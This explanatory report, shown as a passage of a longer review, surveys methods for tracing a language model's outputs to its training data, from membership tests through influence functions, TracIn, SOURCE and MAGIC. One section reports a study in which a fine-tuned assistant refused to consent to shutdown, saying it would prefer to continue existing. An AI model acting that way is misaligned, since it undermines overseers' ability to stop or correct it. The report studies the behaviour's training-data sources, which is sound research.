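The measured effect also depends on the format of the text. For some papers, the researchers trained the model on the LaTeX source, the marked-up file used to produce the PDF. When they tested the model on text from the PDF of the same paper, they measured only about 35% of the effect, with a margin of error from 10% to 53%. An investigator who tests a PDF of the worksheet could therefore miss much of the trace if the developer trained on a web version.

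### What survives post-training

The models people use have usually been trained further to act as assistants. Banaei and colleagues applied AI2's full post-training recipe to both their model and AI2's mid-trained model, with the same data, order and seeds. The recipe starts with supervised fine-tuning on example responses. Preference optimization then trains the model to favor better responses over worse ones, and reinforcement learning rewards it for solving math problems correctly and following precise instructions.

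| After this stage | Average effect (nats per token) | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | 0.0221 | 0.767 | 3.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.0155 | 0.731 | 3.7% |
| Preference optimization | 0.0199 | 0.708 | 4.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0196 | 0.697 | 4.7% |

About 89% of the average effect remained after post-training, so post-training does not reliably remove evidence that a document was in the data. But it did change which documents showed the effect most strongly. The correlation between a pair's effect before and after post-training was only 0.32, and the AUC for StackExchange posts, which had been the easiest to identify, fell from 0.962 to 0.745. A document that shows a strong effect in the mid-trained model may therefore not show one in the assistant built from it.

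Collections can still be detected, but the test is less efficient because documents vary more from one another. By the same calculation as before, it would require about 21 matched pairs instead of 13, and the reference model would need to have gone through the same post-training.

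## What influence functions estimate, and how training length and model size change the answer

Banaei and colleagues could measure what their documents had added because they repeated a whole training stage. An investigator with billions of candidate documents can't do that for each one. Influence functions use the finished model to estimate any document's leave-one-out effect. Frank Hampel introduced the idea in statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017. In neural networks, the estimates often differ from the results of actual retraining, and researchers have argued over whether the estimates are wrong or measure something else.

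### Deriving the formula

Write L(z, θ) for the loss on example z of a model with parameters θ. Training looks for the parameters θ* with the lowest average loss over n examples. Now give one example, z, a small extra weight ε:

θ(ε) = the parameters that minimize (1/n) × Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε × L(z, θ)

Setting ε = 0 gives ordinary training. Setting ε = −1/n cancels z's share of the average, which amounts to removing z from the data. Setting ε = +1/n amounts to adding a second copy of z.

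At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for every value of ε:

(1/n) × Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) + ε × ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Differentiating this with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives:

H × dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes curvature, meaning how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. The result is the rate at which the best parameters shift as z gains weight. Removing z changes the weight by −1/n, so we multiply the rate by −1/n, which treats the shift as a straight line. Multiplying by the gradient of the test text then turns the shift in parameters into a change in loss:

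effect of removing z ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(test)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

A positive number means that training on z made the test text more likely, as with the leave-one-out effect. Some papers instead report the effect of adding weight, which reverses the sign. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) does this, so a negative score there marks a helpful example.

The two gradients show which changes to the parameters would most affect the loss on z and on the test text. If those changes don't overlap, the effect is close to zero. The inverse Hessian divides each direction by its curvature. Removing one example barely shifts the minimum in a steep direction, because even a small move would sharply raise the loss on the training data as a whole. The shift can be much larger in a flat direction, where the other examples hardly constrain the parameters.

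Suppose a model has only two parameters, with curvatures of 10 and 0.5. The gradient of the chemistry worksheet is (2, 1), and the gradient of the sentence recommending bromide is (3, 1). The dot product of the gradients is 6 + 1 = 7, mostly from the first parameter. Dividing each term by its parameter's curvature gives 6/10 + 1/0.5 = 2.6, mostly from the second. With 1,000 training examples, the estimated effect of removing the worksheet is 0.0026 nats.

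The product of the test gradient and the inverse Hessian is the same for every training document, so an investigator can compute it once for the bromide sentence and then needs only one gradient and one multiplication per document.

### Damping and EK-FAC

The derivation assumes that the training loss has a single minimum and that training has fully reached it. Some simple models, such as regularized logistic regression, meet both conditions when fully trained, but neural networks usually meet neither.

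A large network has many different parameter settings that fit its data equally well, so the loss is flat in some directions. The formula divides by the curvature, which is zero in those directions. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save compute or avoid overfitting, so some curvatures can be negative. If the second curvature in the example were −0.1 instead of 0.5, the sum would be −9.4 instead of 2.6, and the worksheet would appear to have made the bromide sentence less likely.

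Researchers usually make two changes to prevent this. They replace H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, G, which treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters and has no negative curvatures for the usual losses. They also add a small positive number λ to the curvature in every direction, which they call damping:

effect of removing z ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(test)ᵀ × (G + λI)⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

With a λ of 0.5, the original example becomes 6/10.5 + 1/1 ≈ 1.57. The flat direction's contribution falls by half, while the steep direction's hardly changes. Damping keeps the calculation stable, but it also changes the answer, and the researcher has to choose the value of λ.

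The size of the matrix is another obstacle. For a model with a billion parameters, G has 10¹⁸ entries. An older method called LiSSA avoids writing the matrix down and approaches the answer through repeated small corrections. Each correction takes at least as much compute as a gradient, and LiSSA often needs thousands of them for every test text. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used a faster approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It works like this:

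1. Treat the layers of the network as independent, so that each has its own smaller curvature matrix.
2. Split each layer's matrix into two much smaller ones. The gradient for a layer's weights is a product of the layer's inputs and the gradient at its outputs. If these vary independently, one matrix for the inputs and one for the output gradients are enough. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, they have 2 million entries in total instead of a trillion.
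3. Use the two small matrices to find the main directions of curvature, and then measure the curvature along each of them from sample gradients. This is the eigenvalue correction, which makes up for some of the error from assuming independence.
4. Add damping to each measured curvature and divide by the result.

The investigator does the fitting only once per model and can reuse it for every question. In tests by Grosse and colleagues, EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA, and both were more accurate than estimates that ignored curvature. Zhu and Cangelosi conclude that EK-FAC has a much smaller error than LiSSA in large models. However, their proof assumes that EK-FAC finds exactly the right directions and errs only in the curvature along them, so it leaves out an important source of error.

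### The charge that influence functions are fragile

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with the results of retraining. They removed one training example at a time, continued training from the finished parameters and recorded the change in loss on a test example. Then they calculated the rank correlation between the estimated and actual changes, where 1 means that the training examples have the same order in both.

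The first experiments used Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, and networks small enough to calculate the Hessian exactly. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and the correlation also fell in deeper networks. On MNIST's handwritten digits, it was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters but only 0.22 for the much deeper ResNet-50. The correlation also depended on weight decay and on the test image, ranging from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images for the same small network.

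For ImageNet, Basu and colleagues found correlations below 0.15, but this is weak evidence against influence functions. They measured the effect of removing one of the 1.2 million training images by training for two more epochs without it. Training for two more epochs on all the images changed the loss on one test image by 0.679, so the extra training could easily have hidden the effect of the missing image.

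Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. They suspect that the retraining procedure causes some of the apparent fragility. In a network trained on MNIST, the test loss jumped during retraining, which suggests that the parameters had left the original minimum. If so, the comparison no longer measures the small shift that the formula describes. However, they also found that the estimates agreed poorly with retraining in larger networks on harder datasets. Their results cast doubt on the Iris findings about width and depth, but not on the broader finding that the estimates often fail to match retraining.

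### Five sources of mismatch

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, agree that the mismatch is real but explain it differently. They divide the difference between an influence estimate and retraining from scratch into five parts:

1. **Warm-start gap.** The formula describes a small shift from the finished parameters. Retraining from scratch can end at quite different parameters that fit the data equally well.
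2. **Proximity gap.** Damping has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the finished parameters, and ordinary retraining has no such penalty.
3. **Non-convergence gap.** If the original run stopped before reaching a minimum, continuing it without one example changes the model partly because the model trains for longer.
4. **Linearization error.** The formula treats a curved path as a straight line.
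5. **Solver error.** LiSSA and similar methods only approximate the product with the inverse curvature.

Linearization and solver error are inaccuracies in the calculation, while the three gaps arise because influence functions estimate something different from what retraining measures. The gaps accounted for most of the mismatch between the two in every model that Bae and colleagues tested.

They therefore define a new target, the proximal Bregman response function or PBRF, which describes the question that influence functions do answer. For the removal of one example z from a model with finished parameters θₛ, it gives the parameters θ that minimize:

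(1/n) × Σ D(new prediction on example i, original prediction on example i) − (1/n) × L(z, θ) + (λ/2) × ‖θ − θₛ‖²

The sum over D increases when the model's predictions on its training data change. D is the Bregman divergence:

D(y, yₛ) = L(y) − L(yₛ) − ∇L(yₛ) × (y − yₛ)

Here y is the new prediction and yₛ the original one. D is the new loss minus the loss given by a straight line extended from the original prediction, so it is zero when the prediction stays the same. The term with L(z, θ) raises the loss on the removed example, and the last term is the damping penalty. The PBRF therefore makes the finished model worse at predicting the worksheet while changing everything else as little as possible.

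The new target also works for a model that stopped training early, because the divergence compares new predictions with the model's own earlier predictions instead of the correct answers. So without the term for the removed example, the model is already at the minimum, however briefly it trained.

Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, from networks trained on MNIST. They then measured the correlation between the influence estimates and the change in test loss under three definitions of the true effect:

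| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP (two hidden layers) | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The estimates match the PBRF well but don't match either kind of retraining. A few examples probably produced the −0.55, because the rank correlation for the same network was 0.01, so the figure doesn't show that influence estimates are reliably backwards. Other differences between runs may also have hidden the tiny effect of removing one digit out of thousands, so the experiment can't show how well influence functions would predict a leave-one-out effect averaged over many runs.

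### How the length of training changes the estimate

Bae and colleagues also varied the training conditions for the MLP and found that the non-convergence gap shrank with more epochs, as we would expect when a model gets closer to a minimum. Longer training doesn't remove the other gaps, because retraining from scratch can still end at a different minimum and damping still keeps the estimate close to the finished parameters.

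The non-convergence gap matters most for language models. When Bae and colleagues trained a small two-layer transformer on a standard collection of text, this gap contributed more to the mismatch than any other source. They stopped training after ten epochs because the model started to overfit after a few. Large language models are often trained on most of their data only once, so their training probably stops further from a minimum, although Bae and colleagues tested nothing close to that size.

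More damping reduces both calculation errors but widens the proximity gap. Nobody can set λ to make every source of mismatch small at once.

The linearization error also rose sharply, and the warm-start gap grew, as Bae and colleagues removed a larger share of the data. If thirty worksheets teach the bromide swap, the sum of their influence scores can therefore be far from the effect of removing all thirty.

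Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on several tasks in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* and found that the method performed poorly in most settings. They attribute this to errors in the curvature calculation and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. More fundamentally, they argue that a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behavior, which would remain a problem even if the calculation were exact.

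### Whether the replacement question is useful

The investigator wants to know whether the model would have given the bromide advice if it had never trained on the worksheet. The PBRF instead describes the effect of adjusting the finished model to predict the worksheet less well, which can give a different answer. For example, the worksheet may have given the model an early, general idea that similar salts are interchangeable, and training on many later documents may have built on it. Adjusting the finished model could leave that idea intact, while a model that never saw the worksheet might not have formed it. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss changes of this kind, in which training reorganizes how a model represents information.

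The formula also does not account for when the model read a document. Two identical copies of the worksheet, one read at step 10,000 and the other at step 90,000, get the same score, though methods that follow the training path can give them different scores. A text that was never in the training data also gets a score, because the formula needs only its gradient. A high score is therefore no evidence that a document was in the training data.

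Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions can be more useful than retraining when a model stopped training early, because the effect of training for longer is only a distraction. This is a good argument against retraining that continues from the finished parameters, but it doesn't apply to a new run of the same length without the worksheet, which is the comparison the investigator would ideally make.

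The replacement question can still be useful in practice if high-scoring documents matter in real retraining. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this for 15 points of English grammar, such as choosing "themselves" over "herself" after a plural subject. The researchers trained five models of about 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each point of grammar, they used EK-FAC to rank the training sentences by how much they supported the correct choice. They set aside the sentences that directly contained the construction, removed the 60,000 highest-ranked of the rest and trained again from scratch.

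Removing the chosen sentences lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for all 15 points of grammar and in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences chosen for one point of grammar lowered accuracy on that point by a median of 11.4 percentage points, but lowered accuracy on the others by only 0.3.

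This is good evidence that influence scores can find groups of documents that matter, even though the theory doesn't guarantee it. It is only weak evidence about any single sentence, because a group of 60,000 can have a large effect even if many of its members have none. The models also trained for up to 40 epochs, which is unusually long for a language model and should shrink the non-convergence gap.

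### Influence in larger models

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Calculating a gradient for every training document would have taken as much compute as pretraining, so they searched only part of the data. For some questions, they first picked the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the text being explained. For others, they scanned at least 10 million unfiltered passages of 512 tokens, using the same scan for many questions.

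In one test, a user told an AI assistant that an experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down. The assistant declined and wrote that it would prefer to continue existing and learning. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 passages shared short strings of words with this answer but had little or no connection in meaning. One was about Anglican churches that had grown used to "existing under their own authority", and another argued that an Israeli government had no right to "continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage came from a science fiction story where a ship's computer named Hal talks with crew members who are about to leave it. The next was about a man close to death in a desert.

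Other questions showed the same pattern. When the assistant rejected a proposed trade between helpfulness and harmlessness, it warned of "a race to the bottom". The most influential passage for the smallest model used the same phrase but was about parody, while the one for the largest model was about how to design an AI agent's goals to avoid damage. If influence becomes more abstract with scale, a search for similar wording will miss more relevant documents for a large model than for a small one.

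Several limitations make this less certain. The answers came from a fine-tuned assistant, but the influence calculations used smaller, pretrained models, so they can suggest which texts made such an answer possible but not why the assistant gave it instead of another. The calculations also covered only some of each model's layers. Grosse and colleagues usually left out passages whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, treating them as spurious, although they didn't know whether such results were errors. They checked EK-FAC against the PBRF but not against retraining, so nobody knows how the shutdown answer would change if the story about Hal were removed from the training data.

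Influence was also spread widely. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question. Grosse and colleagues plotted the highest scores for eight questions in the 52-billion-parameter model. By these estimates, adding another copy of a passage rarely raised the log-probability of the whole answer by more than 0.1 nats, and never by more than 1. Even 1 nat is small compared with the information in these answers. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the models learned these answers from many documents, though the data they didn't search could contain a more influential passage.

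Word order also had a surprisingly large effect. A passage had substantial influence only if the words related to the question came before the words related to the answer. If the bromide question mentions chloride and the answer mentions bromide, a worksheet that always mentions bromide first could get a score near zero.

### Using a small model as a stand-in

Influence calculations and retraining are much easier on a small model, so an investigator might hope to apply results from a small model to a large one. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested whether changes in training data have similar effects on models of different sizes. They trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten data mixtures, such as text from a single source or text selected by an algorithm. Then they checked whether the mixtures that gave a small model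 a low loss on a test set did the same for the largest model.

Results for a 57-million-parameter model generally correlated strongly with those for the largest model, even though the small model used 175 times less compute. It used so much less because it had about 13 times fewer parameters and also trained on less text. The smallest model used 370 times less compute than the largest, and its losses still correlated well with the largest model's on four of the six test sets, but poorly on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering. A small model's results could help predict a larger model's even on tasks where the small model's answers were no better than random guesses.

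Khaddaj and colleagues also calculated attribution scores with small image classifiers and used the scores to predict the behavior of a large one. They judged the predictions by the rank correlation between the predicted losses and the large model's actual losses after training on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet, this correlation was low even when the scores came from the large model itself (0.21), and it fell only slightly, to 0.19, when they came from a classifier 1,000 times smaller.

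These results seem to conflict with the finding that influence becomes more abstract in larger models, but the two studies measured different things. Khaddaj and colleagues changed whole data mixtures and mostly compared average losses, while Grosse and colleagues ranked individual passages by their influence on individual answers. The largest language model Khaddaj and colleagues trained was also smaller than the smallest one Grosse and colleagues studied. A small model could probably help the investigator predict whether dropping a whole chemistry website would matter, but there is much less reason to trust it to identify the worksheet.

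### A controlled test of what the scores find

Most studies of influence in pretraining judge the top-ranked documents by whether they look relevant. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, built a test in which they knew which documents had taught the model something. They worked in three steps:

1. Choose a property, such as a point of grammar or a fact, and separate the training sentences that contain it from the rest.
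2. Train one model on everything and another without those sentences. Keep only the test questions that the full model gets right and the other gets wrong, since these depend on the removed sentences.
3. Rank the training sentences by influence on those questions, and count how many of the top ten contain the property.

They trained GPT-2-style models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens and compared three ways of handling curvature. GradSim ignores it, TrackStar estimates it from compressed gradients, and K-FAC estimates it as EK-FAC does but without the eigenvalue correction. To focus on the property, they ranked sentences by their influence on a correct test sentence minus their influence on an almost identical incorrect one. They also tried BM25, a standard search method that scores documents by the words they share with a query.

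The best influence method for each property achieved these results in the models trained on the most text:

| Property | Share of the top ten sentences that contained it |
|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there are" ("there are few cars") | up to 86% |
| Word order in "which" questions, and words such as "anymore" that need a negative | up to 51% |
| Reflexives ("the boy hurt himself") | up to 30% |
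| Facts, model trained on openly licensed text | up to 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | up to 26% |

K-FAC was the best method for all four points of grammar and TrackStar was the best for facts, while GradSim was generally the weakest. BM25 found sentences with reflexives every time and matched the best influence method on "which" questions, but did worse on everything else. The amount of training text made only a modest difference for most points of grammar, but results for reflexives were clearly better in models trained on less text. The models trained on the most text were also larger, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

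A sentence without the property can still have helped the model. For "the boy hurt himself", the top-ranked sentences included structures like "the boy hurt his knee", which also link a pronoun to its subject. Dai and colleagues found that removing this kind of indirect evidence lowers accuracy, so a low share in the table doesn't mean the ranking is wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues didn't remove the top-ranked sentences and retrain, so their results can't show how many of them mattered.

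The results for facts are more worrying for an investigator. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences under K-FAC mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and only 19% mentioned both. Some of the top sentences were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", probably because the researchers scaled every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short sentence. Removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%, so the model must have used other text to answer many of the questions.

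Subtracting a document's influence on an incorrect sentence from its influence on the correct one was essential for reflexives and for words like "anymore", but made little difference for facts. The investigator could try the same approach, ranking documents by their influence on the bromide sentence minus their influence on a safe answer to the same question.

Sindlinger and colleagues conclude that influence functions find relevant training data on average, but they describe their faithfulness as limited. They warn that the method can identify the wrong data as the source of a behavior, which can lead people to blame someone unfairly or remove the wrong documents.

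## How a training example's influence changes during a run and between runs

Stopping training before the loss reaches a minimum causes one of the five mismatches that Bae, Ng and colleagues found between influence estimates and retraining. A one-parameter model is enough to show how much stopping early can matter.

### How quickly an example takes effect

Suppose the average training loss is a parabola with curvature h, and gradient descent lowers it with a learning rate of r. Each step moves the parameter a fraction rh of the remaining distance to the minimum. Removing one of the n training examples shifts the minimum by about g/(nh), where g is the example's gradient. The influence function reports the effect of this whole shift, but a short run covers only part of the distance:

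share of the converged effect after T steps = 1 − (1 − rh)^T

With a learning rate of 0.1, an example has 89% of its converged effect after 10 steps if the curvature is 2, but only about 10% if the curvature is 0.1. At the lower curvature, it reaches 99% after 500 steps.

This can change which document looks responsible. For example, a model might have two parameters, one with each curvature, and 1,000 training examples. The chemistry worksheet affects the bromide sentence only through the steep direction, where the product of their gradients is 6, while a forum post affects it only through the flat direction, where the product is 1.

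| Document | Effect after 10 steps (nats) | Effect after 500 steps | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worksheet (curvature 2) | 0.0027 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 |
| Forum post (curvature 0.1) | 0.0010 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 |

After 10 steps, the worksheet has almost three times as much influence as the post, but the end-of-run formula ranks the post far above the worksheet. When training is short, the formula overstates influence in directions that the model learns slowly.

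In this example, every step uses every document. If training uses a document only once, each later step multiplies that document's effect by 1 − rh. Ten steps later, 11% of the effect remains in the steep direction and 90% in the flat one. An accurate attribution method therefore has to account for how an effect builds up and how later training reduces it.

### TracIn: adding up the steps

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposed TracIn, which measures a training example's influence over the steps of a run. In its ideal form, TracIn measures the loss on the bromide sentence before and after every step that trains on the worksheet, and adds up the reductions. If each step used a single document, the scores of all the documents would sum exactly to the total fall in the sentence's loss over the run.

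Nobody knows in advance which sentence they will want to explain, so the practical version estimates these reductions from saved checkpoints:

score = Σ over checkpoints of learning rate × ∇L(worksheet) · ∇L(bromide sentence)

This requires a handful of checkpoints, the learning rates, and a gradient for every document at every checkpoint.

Pruthi and colleagues tested TracIn by mislabeling 10% of the images in a training set. They then ranked the images by each one's influence on its own loss, which should be high for mislabeled images. More than 80% of the mislabeled images were in the top fifth of TracIn's ranking, compared with less than 50% for influence functions. Both methods covered only the network's last layer in this test.

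The results depended on the choice of checkpoint. An early checkpoint ranked more mislabeled deer and frogs near the top, while a later one ranked more mislabeled trucks there, probably because the network learned these classes at different times. In a smaller network, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the final checkpoint, by which point the loss had flattened and the gradients were small.

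TracIn doesn't account for how later training steps erode an example's effect. If the gradients in the two-parameter example stayed constant, the worksheet's score after 500 steps would be 0.3 nats, a hundred times its real effect. Shrinking gradients limit this error in practice, but a TracIn score still doesn't estimate the effect of removing the document.

TracIn can give a training example credit for the steps in which it lowered the loss, which Pruthi and colleagues consider an advantage when the data contains near-copies. Deleting one of thirty similar worksheets may change nothing, but TracIn can still give each of them credit. This helps an investigator find the group, but it doesn't show that any one worksheet was necessary.

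### The linear datamodeling score

To compare methods that do try to predict the effect of removing data, researchers mostly use the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which Park and colleagues introduced in *TRAK* (2023). It works like this:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, such as 100 subsets that each contain half of it.
2. Train a model on each subset, ideally several times, and record its average loss on a test text.
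3. Predict the result for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the documents in it.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the results, and average it over many test texts.

A score of 1 means the method put the subsets in exactly the right order, and guessing would give a score of 0. If there were four subsets and the method swapped the top two, the score would be 0.8.

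The LDS measures only how well a method orders its predictions, so a method can score well even if all its estimates are ten times too large. It also tests random groups of documents, so a high score is good evidence that the method's scores carry information about the data as a whole, but weaker evidence that its top-ranked document belongs there.

### SOURCE: dividing the run into segments

Differentiating through every training step would account for how an example's effect grows and fades, but the obvious way to do this requires storing the parameters at every step. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) report in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that the largest model anyone had applied it to had about 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, approximates the calculation by dividing the run into a few segments and treating the gradients, curvature and learning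 rate as constant within each one.

For a segment of K steps, SOURCE uses two factors in each direction of curvature h:

build-up = (1 − e^(−rKh)) / h

survival = e^(−rKh)

SOURCE computes a document's build-up and a survival factor for each segment of training. The formula for the build-up is almost the same as the formula for the parabola. The survival factor is the share of an earlier effect that remains after the segment. To attribute a behavior to a document from the first of three segments, SOURCE multiplies the document's build-up in that segment by the survival factors of the next two.

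The build-up factor behaves much like 1/(h + λ), where λ is the damping in influence functions and equals 1/(rK). Damping therefore has roughly the same effect as stopping training early. In the two-parameter example, 10 steps correspond to a λ of 1, which lowers the forum post's estimate from 0.0100 to 0.0009, close to the true 0.0010.

Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints in most experiments, so SOURCE took about six times as much computation as influence functions. On most tasks it had the highest LDS of the methods they compared. Its advantage was clearest in two situations where influence functions should perform poorly. In one, the researchers trained networks for only three epochs on data with 30% corrupted labels. SOURCE did best there, and influence functions did worse than TracIn, although they had done better than TracIn on well-trained models.

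In the other, they trained networks on one dataset and then on a second, and asked how the first had affected the final model. For example, a network learned digits rotated by four different angles and then digits rotated by a fifth. Influence functions cannot separate the stages, so the researchers had to pool the data. SOURCE again did better. This resembles tracing an assistant's advice back through fine-tuning to pretraining, but the networks were small and the stages were similar.

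SOURCE doesn't require the exact point at which a document appeared in training, because it averages over all the positions within a segment. It can therefore distinguish a copy in pretraining from one in mid-training, but not two copies at different points in the same segment.

### MAGIC: differentiating through the whole run

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids SOURCE's approximations. It starts from the finished model's loss on the test text and works backward through training. At each step, it calculates how giving each document in the batch slightly more weight would have changed the final loss, including through the effects on all later steps. This requires the exact parameters, optimizer state and batch at every step, but the method saves only a few of these states and reruns parts of training to recover the rest.

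MAGIC's predictions were far more accurate than those of earlier methods. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training data, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a 2-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned with LoRA. The best earlier method scored 0.25 on the first task, and none did better than chance on the second. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss, while the other methods' estimates were not of the right order of magnitude.

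Quirke and colleagues compared four methods on GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, by retraining it 400 times:

| Method | What it needs from the run | Approximate cost | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | Final model | One compressed gradient per document | 0.184 |
| EK-FAC | Final model | One gradient per document, plus fitting the curvature | 0.257 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | EK-FAC's cost times the number of checkpoints | 0.387 |
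| MAGIC | Every step, saved or rerun | 3 to 5 training runs per question | 0.983 |

The compute figures are general estimates, and the one for MAGIC comes from Ilyas and Engstrom. MAGIC can require the least compute for a single question, because the other methods have to process the whole training set first. For a thousand questions, MAGIC would require as much compute as thousands of training runs, whereas EK-FAC would require hardly more than it does for one.

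MAGIC's accuracy also falls as the share of removed data grows toward 20%, because the method is a straight-line approximation around the original data. It requires training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in a document's weight have steady, predictable effects on the result. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, so a developer may have to modify them. One workaround is to start the analysis a few hundred steps into training, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the data used before that point.

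The published tests cover small training runs. The GPT-2 experiment trained on 4,608 passages of 512 tokens, four times each. An investigator could reasonably use MAGIC to ask whether fine-tuning data caused the bromide advice, if the developer can repeat the fine-tuning run exactly. Asking the same question about pretraining data would take several times the compute of pretraining.

### The same document can help early and harm later

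Attribution methods that use a single checkpoint can give different results depending on the checkpoint. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* that a later checkpoint sometimes gives a lower LDS than an earlier one. Epoch 5 was the best choice for a network trained on handwritten digits but a poor one for a network trained on photos. They leave the reason as an open question.

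One possible reason is that a document's influence really does change as the model learns. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, studied this with Bayesian influence functions, which don't require a minimum or an inverse Hessian. Starting from a checkpoint, they take many small, noisy training steps while pulling the parameters back toward the checkpoint. This produces a sample of nearby models that fit the data about equally well. The influence is then a covariance:

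influence of document i on text j = −Cov(loss on i, loss on j)

Suppose three nearby models have losses of 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4 on the worksheet, and 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 on the bromide sentence. The models that predict the worksheet better also predict the sentence better. Giving the worksheet more weight would favor those models and so make the sentence more likely. The covariance is 0.01 and the influence is −0.01. A negative influence means that the worksheet lowers the loss on the sentence.

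Lee and colleagues use this definition to predict what happens when a model moves from one stage of learning to the next. During the change, some of the sampled models belong to the old stage and a share p belongs to the new one. The covariance is then the average covariance within each stage plus an extra term:

extra covariance = p(1 − p) × (change in loss on i between stages) × (change in loss on j between stages)

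If the new stage lowers both losses by 0.4, the extra covariance is 0.04 when p is 0.5 but only 0.008 when p is 0.05. Influence should therefore peak in the middle of a transition. If the new stage improves one loss and worsens the other, the extra covariance is negative and can reverse the sign of the total. The sign can also change because the covariance within the old stage differs from the covariance within the new one.

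They tested these predictions on a tiny network that learns the features of eight living things. It first learns to distinguish animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. At first, training on "dog" helps the network with "sparrow", because both are animals. Later it makes the network worse on "sparrow", because the network is learning how birds differ from mammals. The influence of "dog" on other animals peaked when the network was starting to separate them.

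Retraining without "dog" produced a similar rise and fall in the losses on the other items. The researchers displayed the sampler settings that best matched the retraining results, which makes this agreement less impressive. However, a separate mathematical derivation and ordinary influence functions with damping both gave the same pattern.

In another check, they removed "dog" for only 100 of the 10,000 epochs and varied when the gap occurred. Removing it around epoch 3,000 did the most harm to the network's learning of "cat", and removing it around epoch 6,000 helped the most. The measured influence was also at its extremes around those epochs. They measured the loss during the 100-epoch gap, so this shows when "dog" mattered to learning, but not whether a brief absence would still affect the finished network.

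### Stages in language models

Lee and colleagues then measured influence between types of tokens in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters. Very early in training, learning from opening brackets helped the model predict closing brackets, and vice versa, but the two soon began to interfere as the model learned to tell them apart. Influence among tokens that complete a repeated pattern, such as the second half of a name that appeared earlier in the text, began to grow around step 128, peaked near step 30,000 and declined after that. This timing roughly matches earlier findings on when Pythia models develop induction heads, the attention heads that continue such patterns. Eichin and colleagues, who split Pythia's training steps into separate effects, also found a reversal early in training, when other data began to overwrite often-repeated passages.

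The strongest evidence that timing matters comes from an intervention in which researchers trained several copies of a 3-million-parameter model with the same starting parameters and data order. In each copy, they quadrupled the weight of the pattern-completing tokens for a different period of 500 steps. Without the extra weight, induction heads formed at around step 7,000. Extra weight during the first 1,500 steps delayed them or prevented them from forming properly, while extra weight after step 4,000 made them form as early as step 5,000. The experiment used one very small model and one random seed, so the exact times mean little for other models.

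These results are a problem for methods that report one total for the whole run. If the worksheet made the bromide sentence more likely in one stage and less likely in another, the two effects could cancel out. A total near zero might correctly predict that removing the worksheet would change little, but it would hide the worksheet's effect in both stages. A large influence at one checkpoint, meanwhile, doesn't show that the effect lasted. Like an ordinary influence score, influence at a checkpoint can even be large for a document the model hasn't been trained on.

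The theory also describes an idealized Bayesian learner, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that its connection to ordinary training is unproven. Their experiments support the prediction that influence can peak and change sign, but don't show how often this happens for whole documents in large models.

### The same data with another seed

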